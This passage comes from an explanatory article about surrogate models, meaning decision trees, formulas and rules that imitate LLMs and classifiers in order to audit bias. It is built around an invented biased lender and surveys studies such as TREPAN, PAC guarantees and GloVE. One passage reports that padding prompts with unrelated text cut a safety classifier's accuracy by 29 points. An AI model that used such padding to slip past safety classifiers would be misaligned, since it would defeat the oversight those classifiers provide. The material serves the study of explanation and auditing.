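The program therefore asks about an income of 40 at the root. The model refuses everyone below that, so this branch ends in a leaf. For the other branch, the district is now the best question. Everyone left in district A gets the loan, and in district B an income of 55 separates the rest perfectly. The finished tree has a depth of three, meaning at most three questions on any path, and it recovers the lender's rule exactly:

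- Income below 40: refuse
- Income of 40 or more
  - District A: approve
  - District B
    - Income below 55: refuse
    - Income of 55 or more: approve

A program that picks one question at a time can miss a better tree. With the district question at the root, one income question on each side would complete the rule at a depth of two. The program doesn't start with the district because its gain at the root is only 0.01. With the depth limited to two, the program still tests whether income is at least 40 and then tests the district. Both leaves under the district question predict approval, because the model approves three quarters of the applicants in B with incomes of at least 40. The tree's predictions therefore don't show the bias.

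Finding the best tree is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that practical methods therefore rely on shortcuts, but that exact methods have become more feasible as computers have improved. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that these exact methods could build surrogates if given the model's answers instead of the correct ones.

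### Stopping and pruning

Without a limit, the program keeps adding questions until every leaf contains only one answer. For a real LLM, that could produce hundreds of leaves, many of them fitted to a few odd cases. One can stop early, for example at a maximum depth or when a node has too few examples, or grow a large tree and then prune it by cutting off branches that contribute little.

Both involve a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes as a sum to minimise. For a tree, a simple version is

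$$\text{share of answers that differ from the model's} + \lambda \times \text{number of questions}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a question. A tree that only asks whether the income is at least 40 differs from the lender's model on 1.9% of applications. The full tree never differs but has two more questions. It is therefore the better choice only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.94 percentage points. If one applicant in twenty lived in B instead of one in ten, the limit would be half that. The smaller a group is, the sooner pruning removes the questions that matter only to that group.

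### A tree with a fidelity of 98%

The one-question tree has a fidelity of 98.1%, but it leaves out the district. It predicts that the model approved the applicant with an income of 45 in district B, when the model actually refused that applicant.

All its errors concern applicants in B with incomes from 40 up to 55. They make up 15/80 of the people in B, so the fidelity there is 81.3%:

| Applicants | Fidelity of the one-question tree |
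|---|---|
| Everyone | 98.1% |
| District A | 100% |
| District B | 81.3% |
| Everyone with an income of 40 or more | 97.5% |
| District B, income from 40 up to 55 | 0% |

State and colleagues also use fidelity at a single leaf, the estimated probability that the model agrees with the tree on inputs that reach that leaf. This is more specific than overall fidelity, but it doesn't help here. The refused applicant's leaf has a fidelity of 97.5%, so giving the applicant that figure would make a wrong prediction sound nearly certain.

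Overall fidelity also depends on who is in the sample. With equal numbers of applicants from A and B, the same tree would have a fidelity of 90.6%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. An auditor can do this by computing fidelity separately for each district, but must first think to check district.

An auditor can also look at the applications on which the tree and the model disagree. In 1,000 random applications, there would be about 19 disagreements, all involving applicants from B, where only a tenth of all applicants live. Noticing this pattern, the auditor can add the missing questions to the tree. With a real LLM, the disagreements would follow a less clear pattern, and nobody would know the true rule. *Pando* (2026) therefore trains language models to follow known decision trees, so that researchers can check explanations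 against those trees.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem with neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates had high fidelity to a network but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, a program that generates new inputs when it needs them. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples as the tree gets deeper. Of 1,000 real loan applications, only about 75 would come from people in B with incomes of at least 40, and the program would have to choose the question at that node using only those 75. TREPAN can generate as many more examples as it needs because it can query the model it imitates.

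TREPAN begins by having the neural network label the original training examples. At each node, it generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, and the network labels those too. It picks each feature's value at random, according to how common the value is in the training data. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

TREPAN also allows questions with several conditions, of which a minimum number must hold. The lender's entire rule fits into one such question, which requires at least two of three conditions: the income is at least 40, the income is at least 55, and the applicant lives in A. TREPAN searches for these questions by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time. It would miss the lender's rule because no intermediate pair of conditions separates the answers better than "income at least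 40" alone.

To decide which node to work on next, TREPAN calculates

$$\text{priority} = \text{share of inputs that reach the node} \times (1 - \text{fidelity at the node})$$

After the income question at the root, the node for incomes of 40 or more has a priority of $0.75 \times 0.025$, or about 0.019, which is the share of all applications that the tree gets wrong there. The algorithm splits higher-priority nodes first, so the tree may reach its size limit before it splits nodes where the errors affect only a small group.

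TREPAN may also stop before it reaches that limit. In the experiments, it turned a node into a leaf once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there got the same answer. The lender's model approves 97.5% of applicants with incomes of at least 40, so TREPAN would stop after one question and return the tree that omits the bias. If the setting required 99% of the inputs to get the same answer, TREPAN would go on to find the district.

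Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks trained for four tasks: predicting heart disease, predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, and recognising two kinds of DNA sequence. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the data with a standard program, C4.5, and pruned them.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
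|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA: promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| DNA: protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees trained on the data in all four tasks, although the difference for promoters could be due to chance. They were also small, with 9 to 12 questions on average. For protein coding, the C4.5 trees had 155 questions and TREPAN's had 10, though some of TREPAN's questions contained several conditions. On promoters, TREPAN's tree matched the correct label more often than it matched the network's answer, even though it was meant to explain the network.

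TREPAN needs only black-box access, so it could also imitate an LLM that makes decisions about forms. Building a tree of 15 questions, the limit in the experiments, could take around 15,000 queries. The forms TREPAN generates can be unrealistic, because it chooses each value independently. If the forms listed age, TREPAN might generate one for a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The tree could then use some of its questions to classify unrealistic applicants.

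### Turning text into features

A decision tree can only use features that someone has defined, such as income or district, while an LLM receives text. An auditor building a tree to imitate an LLM therefore has to decide which features of the text to record.

Text is easiest to convert into features when it is made from a form or a template. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, had BERT-type models fill in the pronoun in sentences about a person's birth period, place and occupation. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave them 22 yes-or-no features and 360 possible sentences. Each sentence has its own set of feature values, so the conversion loses no information.

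Even with a form, the choice of features limits what the tree can show. If the auditor of the invented lender leaves out the district, no tree can use it, and fidelity cannot exceed 98.1%. If the auditor records incomes in bands of ten, the threshold of 55 falls in the middle of a band. The tree must then give everyone in B with an income from 50 up to 60 the same answer, which is wrong for half of them.

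For free text, the simplest features record whether a particular word occurs. These features can work well for film reviews but poorly for loan applications, because the tree treats "45" and "46" as unrelated words and would need a separate question for each income. Grouping related features can also make the questions easier to follow. *Concept Tree* (2019), a variant of TREPAN, builds each question from features that belong to the same concept.

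A second language model can also tag each text with concepts, such as "asks for a weapon" or "is about cooking". In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) compared their concept-based method with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to important words. They tested both on two models that judge whether a text is harmful. One of these models wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The concept-based method has an LLM suggest concepts for and against that label, such as distressing imagery and a culinary context, and keeps only those that fit the words that most affected the judge's answer. It then merges similar concepts from many texts into a short list of rules.

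For the judge Granite Guardian, the concept rules matched the word tree's fidelity on one of seven datasets and exceeded it on the other six. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the concept rules reached 98% and the word tree 34%. Results were mixed for the other judge, LlamaGuard. On HarmBench, the word tree reached 99% and the concept rules 97%. A surrogate that labels everything harmful would also score well if the judge calls nearly every HarmBench request harmful, so these high figures are limited evidence of good imitation.

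The opposite problem appeared on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that sound harmful. The word tree agreed with LlamaGuard on 63% of prompts, slightly more than the concept rules did, but most of that agreement was on one of the two labels. Its F1 score, which measures how well it identified the other label, was only 0.08, against 0.66 for the concept rules.

Using concepts also shifts part of the decision to the model that tags the texts. Suppose that model tags loan applications as "financially sound" or not, and its tags mostly match the decisions of the lender's model. A tree with that single question would have high fidelity, but it would not show the applicant whether income or district affected the decision. An auditor should therefore prefer concepts that people can check in the text. *Learning to Explain* (2025) uses whole sentences as features instead. It compares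 the sentences in a text with typical examples, so users can read the examples behind a prediction.

### Trees for a single decision

A surrogate can also imitate the model just on inputs close to one case. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which generates variants of the input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple model to the results, giving closer variants more weight. The simple model is usually linear, so it adds up one effect per feature and cannot express that an income of 45 is enough in one district but not in the other. *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2019) replaces the linear model with a tree for this reason.

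In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured how much this helps when explaining a neural network on eight tabular datasets. They measured local fidelity with $R^2$, which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output.

| Dataset | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
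| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Trees were better on six datasets and clearly worse on two. The network's outputs on those two were probably close to linear near the inputs tested, and an ordinary tree can only approximate a slope with steps. A tree with gradual instead of sharp splits beat the ordinary tree on all eight datasets, but its questions no longer have yes-or-no answers. So an ordinary tree often misses a large part of the model's behaviour, even near a single input.

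*LIMEtree* (2020) fits one tree to the probabilities of several possible answers. For text, its features record whether each word is present or removed. A complete tree has one leaf for every combination of features. In tests on images, where the features were parts of the image, a tree two-thirds as deep as a complete one was more faithful than LIME's linear model, and a complete tree had zero error. But a complete tree for ten words has 1,024 leaves, so it lists all the model's answers instead of summarizing them. It also covers only deletions, so it could not show that replacing 45 with 55 would lead to approval.

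What a local tree shows depends on which variants the program generates. For the applicant with an income of 45 in district B, each of the following trees has perfect fidelity on its own set:

| Variants of the application | Tree |
|---|---|
| District B only, incomes from 25 to 65 | Approve if the income is at least 55 |
| Both districts, incomes from 41 to 50 | Approve if the district is A |
| Both districts, incomes from 25 to 65 | The lender's full rule |

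A lender that wanted to hide the bias could choose the variants in the first row and report 100% fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* therefore recommends stating how the neighbourhood was defined and where local and global surrogates disagree.

One can also use a tree to find possible counterfactual explanations, by looking for the smallest change that moves an application to a leaf with the other answer. With the third tree, one would find both an income of 55 and a move to district A. The tree may be wrong, so one still has to run the changed application through the LLM.

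### How many answers are enough

Suppose an auditor draws $m$ applications at random, collects the model's answers and finds a tree that matches all of them. The match could be luck. Ozaki and colleagues limit that risk with a framework from learning theory called PAC ("probably approximately correct").

Call a tree bad if it disagrees with the model on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all applications. A bad tree matches one random answer with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ answers with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If there are $|H|$ possible trees, the probability that any bad one matches every answer is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, the auditor needs

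$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

With a million possible trees, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 169 queries. The auditor can then be 95% confident that a tree matching all 169 answers has at least 90% fidelity. A million is roughly the number of trees with three questions chosen from 22 yes-or-no features. For trees with 15 such questions, the auditor would need 766 queries.

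The guarantee holds only if the auditor draws the applications independently from the same population that the claim is about. The model must always give the same answer to the same application, and the auditor must fix a finite set of possible trees before seeing any answers. The guarantee covers only the average over the population, so the auditor learns little about district B from 169 random applicants. If all 169 came from B, the guarantee would apply to B.

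An auditor needs 841 queries to guarantee 98% fidelity, and the one-question tree still meets that standard because its fidelity is 98.1%. In this simple example, the auditor would notice the problem anyway, because about 16 of the 841 answers would contradict the tree. But a small tree will rarely match every answer of a real LLM, so auditors usually have to accept some errors.

Ozaki and colleagues extend the guarantee to trees that get up to $k$ of the sampled answers wrong. However, the formula they print is not safe to use. At one step, their proof assumes that $\varepsilon^j$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$, which is false for $j = 0$, where $\varepsilon^j$ is 1. With no errors allowed, their formula asks for only 146 queries in the example above, and the limit on the risk is then 21% instead of 5%. A safe condition uses the exact probability that a tree with an error rate of $\varepsilon$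 makes at most $k$ errors:

$$|H| \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} \varepsilon^j (1-\varepsilon)^{m-j} \leq \delta$$

This exact version needs 160 queries if the tree must match every answer and 189 if it may get one wrong. With 2,000 random applications, it allows a tree to disagree with the model 48 times and still be guaranteed 95% fidelity. The one-question tree would disagree about 38 times, so it would usually receive that guarantee despite the biased omission.

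In their experiments, Ozaki and colleagues aimed for a fidelity of at least 80%. They needed trees with 18 questions to match every sampled answer, but 10 questions were enough to keep the errors to five or fewer. The sample size given by their formula ranged from 124 to 546 sentences, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors allowed. Since only 360 sentences were possible, they could have queried the model once on each and calculated the fidelity exactly. Guarantees from random samples are more useful when the possible inputs are too numerous to list, as with loan applications written as free text.

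## What surrogate models have revealed about language models

Ozaki and colleagues developed their guarantees to study whether language models infer a person's gender from their job. They tested two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, small models from 2018 and 2019, with sentences such as "... was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". Their decision trees use the period, place and occupation to predict whether a model starts the sentence with "he" or "she".

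### Pronouns and occupations

The following tree is an invented example of the kind they extracted:

- Nurse: "she"
- Not a nurse
  - Fashion designer: "she"
  - Not a fashion designer
    - Dancer: "she"
    - Not a dancer: "he"

The tree predicts "she" at the first question for any sentence about a nurse, regardless of period or place. Sentences about boxers and violinists both reach "he" after three negative answers, so the tree doesn't show that boxing in particular makes the model choose "he".

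In the real trees, occupation mattered most, followed by birth period and place. Half of the common rules listed by Ozaki and colleagues link nurses to "she", and another 46% link industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he". The results agree with those of Blum and colleagues, who extracted rules from the same models in 2023 with a different algorithm.

With ten questions and 409 queries per tree, average fidelity over all 360 possible sentences ranged from 94.4% for the smaller RoBERTa to 99.1% for the larger BERT. The trees for the smaller RoBERTa matched 98.0% of the answers used to build them, so measuring fidelity on those answers alone would have overstated it.

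The trees show which pronoun a model prefers but not how strongly. A model that gives "she" a probability of 51% for nurses produces the same tree as one that gives it 99%. The evidence also covers only eight occupations and one sentence pattern. But the sentences combine every occupation with every period and place, so a question about the occupation could not predict the pronoun if the model's choice depended on the place alone.

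### Formulas for simulated patients

A surrogate can also be a formula. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, fitted regressions to the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one experiment, they invented 20,000 patients with randomly drawn age, sex, race (Black or White) and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. They asked each model once per patient to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood.

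Doctors estimate GFR with an equation that multiplies several factors, and the researchers fitted the same form to the models' answers:

$$\text{GFR} = \mu \cdot \min\left(\frac{S}{\alpha}, 1\right)^{\beta_1} \cdot \max\left(\frac{S}{\alpha}, 1\right)^{\beta_2} \cdot \gamma^{\text{age}} \cdot \delta^{\text{female}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{Black}}$$

Here $S$ is the creatinine level, and $\alpha$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. "Female" and "Black" are 1 if they apply and 0 if not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the other constants. The value of $\varepsilon$ shows how race changes the estimate when everything else stays the same:

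| Source of the estimate | $\varepsilon$ | Change for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | +15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | +22.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | +0.8% |
| Official equation of 2009 | 1.159 | +15.9% |
| Official equation of 2021 | none | none |

The 2021 equation dropped race because researchers had come to reject adjusting for it. Overestimating GFR can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the formula fitted to Claude's answers gives a GFR of 57 if he is White and 70 if he is Black. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays below 60 for at least three months, so only the White patient's estimate is low enough to suggest the disease.

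GPT-4's figure is close to the 2009 one, which suggests that the model learned the old adjustment from its training texts. But it wasn't simply calculating either official equation. Its estimates averaged 111.7, while the two equations averaged 92.7 and 97.4 for the same patients.

The fitted formulas accounted for 84.0% to 95.7% of the variation in the models' answers. The results for race depend little on this fit. Because the researchers assigned race at random, comparing the average logarithms of the answers for Black and White patients would give nearly the same result without any formula. The formulas assume that race changes every patient's estimate by the same percentage. A decision tree could show an effect limited to older patients, for example, but it would need many steps to approximate a smooth curve.

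All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and the results may not hold for their successors. Han and colleagues also warn that finding no bias doesn't prove there is none, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong inputs or the wrong type of formula.

The largest experiment concerned the risk of heart disease and stroke within ten years. It used 20 risk factors and collected 200,000 replies from each model, ten per patient. Some differences between the models' formulas look like gaps in medical knowledge. A high ratio of waist to hip size, an established risk factor, had a clear effect on Claude's estimates, about a ninth as much effect on GPT-4's, and no significant effect on Gemini's. Higher uric acid slightly lowered Gemini's estimates, although doctors associate it with higher risk.

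Han and colleagues then applied the formulas to 357,113 real people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The formula for GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard medical tools, scoring 0.736 against 0.727 and 0.720 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They took this as support for the formulas as explanations. But the test measures how well the formula predicts what happened to patients, so it doesn't show whether the formula matches GPT-4's answers. A formula can rank patients well and still misdescribe the model for some of them. For example, it gives a healthy 40-year-old woman with typical blood values a risk below −10%, which GPT-4 is very unlikely to have given.

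### Rules for safety classifiers

GloVE is the concept-based method that Gajcin and colleagues compared with a word tree. Its rules give reasons for and against a safety classifier's decision. For example, a classifier might label "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful because it is a request to make a weapon, despite the video game context. When GloVE merges similar concepts, an LLM proposes a common label for them and a second program checks that the label covers them all.

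The fidelity of the rules ranged from 0.57 for LlamaGuard on a dataset from OpenAI to 0.98 for Granite Guardian on HarmBench, across two classifiers and seven datasets.

The researchers also added unrelated text before and after 100 prompts from the OpenAI dataset. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness, which would be good in a safety classifier but is a flaw in an explanation, because rules that described Granite Guardian correctly would have failed along with it. Someone relying on the rules would not have learned that padding a prompt could mislead the classifier.

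In a user study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues saw either the GloVE rules or the word tree's explanation and predicted a classifier's decisions on ten prompts. Those with GloVE were right 60% of the time and those with the word tree 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, and if the groups were equal in size, it amounts to about two predictions out of 90. The GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful. No group worked without an explanation, so it isn't clear whether either kind improved the predictions.

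The researchers report that participants struggled to understand the rules. One reason may be the word "despite". A rule such as "harmful if it requests a weapon, despite a fictional context" applies only when the program finds both concepts in the text, but a reader could easily assume it also covers weapon requests without a fictional context.

GloVE gets its concepts from a separate LLM, whereas *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasons that the model itself gives. It fits a linear formula, valid near one input, that relates the weights of these stated reasons to the model's answers. If changes in the weights hardly predict the answers, the stated reasons probably did not determine them. It needs only black-box access. The tests included film reviews, prompts that look harmful but mostly are not, and medical cases annotated by three gastroenterologists. The results broadly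 agreed with human judgements of explanation quality, but this is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible. The formula has no term for a reason the model never states, so it would miss the district if the invented lender's model did not mention it.

### Rules from inside a classifier

Rules built from words in the text often imitate an LLM poorly, because the model also responds to meaning that no single word carries. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its features from inside the model, which requires white-box access. The study used small Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one task, such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm.

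Their program translates the vectors in the model's middle and later layers into the vocabulary words they most resemble. Each feature records whether a particular word appears anywhere in this translation. The program picks the features that best separate the classifier's two answers and fits either a weighted sum or a logical rule with at most five conditions.

In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the feature "amazing" was active at "soooo" and counted towards a positive verdict. The features "bad" and "worse" outweighed it, so the rule gave the same negative verdict as the classifier. Neither "amazing" nor "worse" occurs in the sentence. Across the six tasks with two possible answers, the word that names a feature appeared in the text in only about 10% of the cases where the feature was active.

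A rule with a single feature matched the classifier's answer 76.7% of the time on average, compared with about 54% for always predicting the more common answer. With 16 features, fidelity reached 88.8%, compared with 71.7% for rules that used 16 words from the text. Fidelity for the 16-feature rules ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam.

High fidelity is easier to reach when a classifier is usually right, because any good rule for the task will then agree with it. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong. The rules gave the same wrong answer for 66.2% of these texts, and the word rules did so for 50.9%. When the researchers kept the features but refitted the weights to the correct answers, the rules still repeated 63.7% of the mistakes. So the rules repeat the classifier's mistakes mostly because of the features, which already reflect how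 the classifier misread the text.

They also tested whether the rules identify text that affects the classifier's decision. They deleted the words where the most influential feature was active and, for comparison, the same number of random words. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often after the targeted deletions than after the random ones. In one toxic comment, the feature "hate" was active on "dark" and "shameless". Deleting them changed the verdict to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

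A further experiment showed that a surrogate can match a classifier's answers more closely while misrepresenting the evidence behind them. The researchers kept each rule fixed but had a small text model predict the 16 features from the text, so that the rule could run without the classifier. When they trained the text model to match the classifier's answers as well as its features, fidelity rose to 93.3%, higher than with the classifier's true features. But the text model got an average of 4.2 of the 16 features wrong, because it had learned to make mistakes that pushed the rule towards the classifier's answer.

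### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Another LLM can serve as the surrogate in place of a simple model, usually to save money. LIME, which imitates a model near one input, typically needs about 1,000 queries per explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way would cost more than $100. They therefore ran LIME and a similar method on small models, mostly from the Qwen 2.5 family, and used the results to explain larger ones.

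The researchers first test the small model on up to 50 inputs. To pass, its explanations must predict the large model's answers to altered inputs at least 90% as well as explanations made from the large model itself. If it passes, they use it only for inputs where both models give the same answer, and generate explanations from the large model for the rest.

For GPT-4o, this reduced the cost to 9.5% of the original on average. The saving was smaller for multiple-choice exam questions, where even the best stand-in only reduced the cost to about a fifth, probably because the models disagreed more often.

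The paper's headline figure of over 90% fidelity is relative to explanations made from GPT-4o itself. On the exam questions, predictions based on explanations from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters matched GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts 80.8% of the time. Explanations from GPT-4o gave 88.0%, so the Qwen explanations were about 92% as accurate. Even these figures may overstate how useful the explanations are, because always predicting the original answer would also score well if most alterations leave the answer unchanged.

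Surrogate models' explanations were useful for correcting prompts. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples that an explanation marked as harmful. On film reviews, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the surrogate's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own. Removing examples at random raised it to only 87.1%.

### The same answers for different reasons

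Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared more directly which parts of the input matter to different models. They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. For each model, they calculated how strongly it leaned towards "yes":

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

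They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$ as a measure of how much that sentence mattered. For every pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median was 0.72 for the answers, but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words. Chance explains little of the gap for sentences, because repeated measurements of the same effects had an $r^2$ of at least 0.91 with each other.

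Much of the agreement on answers arises because both models are usually right. Suppose two models have an average $\ell$ of 4 when the correct answer is "yes" and −4 when it is "no", and each varies independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. If half the correct answers are "yes", the correlation between the models is $16/(16+4) = 0.8$, so $r^2$ is 0.64. This correlation is high only because $\ell$ depends on the correct answer in both models.

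The effect of removing a sentence is a difference between two values of $\ell$ for the same question, so this shared starting point cancels out. When Chlenski and colleagues looked at "yes" and "no" questions separately, most of the gap disappeared:

| Questions | Agreement on answers ($r^2$) | Agreement on effects of sentences ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
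| Correct answer "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "Yes", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "No", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Agreement on the effects of sentences is therefore not always lower than agreement on answers. But high agreement on answers across a mixed set of questions is only weak evidence that two models rely on the same sentences.

The models' internals suggest a further reason. In the open models, removing a sentence moved the internal vector by a similar distance in different models (a median $r^2$ of 0.84). But the answer depends on how far the vector moves in the direction that separates "yes" from "no", and how closely the change lined up with that direction was much less similar across models (0.20). Their attention weights were also very similar (a median of 0.90), but one model's weights explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much each sentence affected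 another model's answer. Similar attention weights in two models are therefore no evidence that one can explain the other.

The table gives some support to the rule of using a stand-in only where both models give the same answer, since they agreed more on sentences when both were right. But many explanations that pass this rule are still poor. Chlenski and colleagues tested how often Qwen 2.5 14B could identify the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen succeeded 82% of the time in the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, but only 47% of the time in the rest. In that first third, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. Selecting the questions where Qwen was most confident did not improve its success rate.

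These findings all concern questions with a few fixed answers. Removing a sentence can also leave the text unnatural. The study left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their providers don't reveal token probabilities.

### Reading a tree as the model's reasoning

A surrogate tree is also chosen because its answers match the model's, so it can use a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the loan form names a bank branch, and everyone from district B applies at the riverside branch, while nobody from district A does. The lender's model ignores the branch. A tree that tests the branch instead of the district would still match the model on every real application, giving it a fidelity of 100%. But it would wrongly imply that applying at another branch would have helped the applicant with an income of 45.

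Testing more ordinary applications would not reveal the mistake, because branch and district always change together. An auditor has to change the branch on one application and keep the district the same. The tree then predicts approval, while the model still rejects the application. To check whether a tree captures what matters to the model, the auditor can change each feature the tree uses in this way and compare how the tree's prediction and the model's decision change. A tree can pass this test and still fail a test of fidelity on real applications, or the reverse.

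The studies of pronouns and kidney function avoided this problem by varying the inputs independently, so their results for occupation and race are good evidence of what changed the models' answers. GloVE's rules come from existing texts, where many features occur together. For example, a request for a weapon may also have an aggressive tone, and a rule that mentions only the weapon could match the classifier's output even if the classifier is responding to the tone. Testing the classifier on a polite request for a weapon and an aggressive request for something harmless would separate the two effects.

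## Tests with planted rules and planted flaws

We can check any explanation of the invented lender's decisions because we know the lender's rule. With a real LLM, we may not know whether an explanation that leaves out the district missed a bias or there was no bias to find. Researchers therefore train a model to follow a rule they chose, or give it a planted flaw (a deliberate error or bias), and then check whether an explanation reveals the rule or flaw.

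### Making sure the model uses the planted cue

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how tests of explanations can mislead when nobody knows which features the model uses. In its hypothetical example, a cancer detector is trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. Because the centre's patients have cancer more often, the detector may learn to rely on the timestamp. Doctors would prefer an explanation that highlights a tumour, but that explanation would then be wrong about the detector. Another common test removes a feature, retrains the model and checks whether accuracy falls. If the retrained model does equally well using another feature, the test wrongly suggests that the original model never used the removed one.

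A planted cue is a useful test only if the model relies on it. In an early test, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues placed every bird in a set of photographs against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020). A small image classifier trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on backgrounds without an animal, so it had learned to use the background. Heat maps of the parts of each image that mattered to the classifier highlighted the background. But Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. A heat map that gave some importance to the bird could therefore have been correct.

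Their remedy is to make the original content useless. They keep each training label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a classifier with two possible answers that ignores the planted cue can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

At $r = 0.5$, a classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of 50%, so any classifier that does much better must be using the cue. In a test on beer reviews, labels were assigned at random, then every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM classifier reached an accuracy of over 97%, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, so a display of the weights would hardly have distinguished them from the other words. Over 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention weight.

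In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted made-up words that determined the label into some film reviews and online comments, then trained classifiers with and without these texts. On new texts where only the made-up words indicated the label, classifiers trained with the altered texts were right at least 99.7% of the time, and those trained without them were right 50% of the time. Some popular explanation methods did poorly even on these simple shortcuts, while one that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT.

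### Flaws the user has not thought of

People usually look for flaws without knowing what they are. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) simulated this with models that estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. They put a hospital's tag on every image from one age group, and counted a model as flawed if adding the tag to other images switched its prediction to that age group for more than 85% of them.

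Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and on those images the explanations did not reliably reveal a problem. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead, the heat maps did poorly even on images that contained it.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation led participants to clearly reject a flawed model unless they knew which cues to look for. Even then, the only kind that led them to do so was the one that measures how much a named concept, such as a striped pattern, affects the prediction.

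### Language models with a hidden rule

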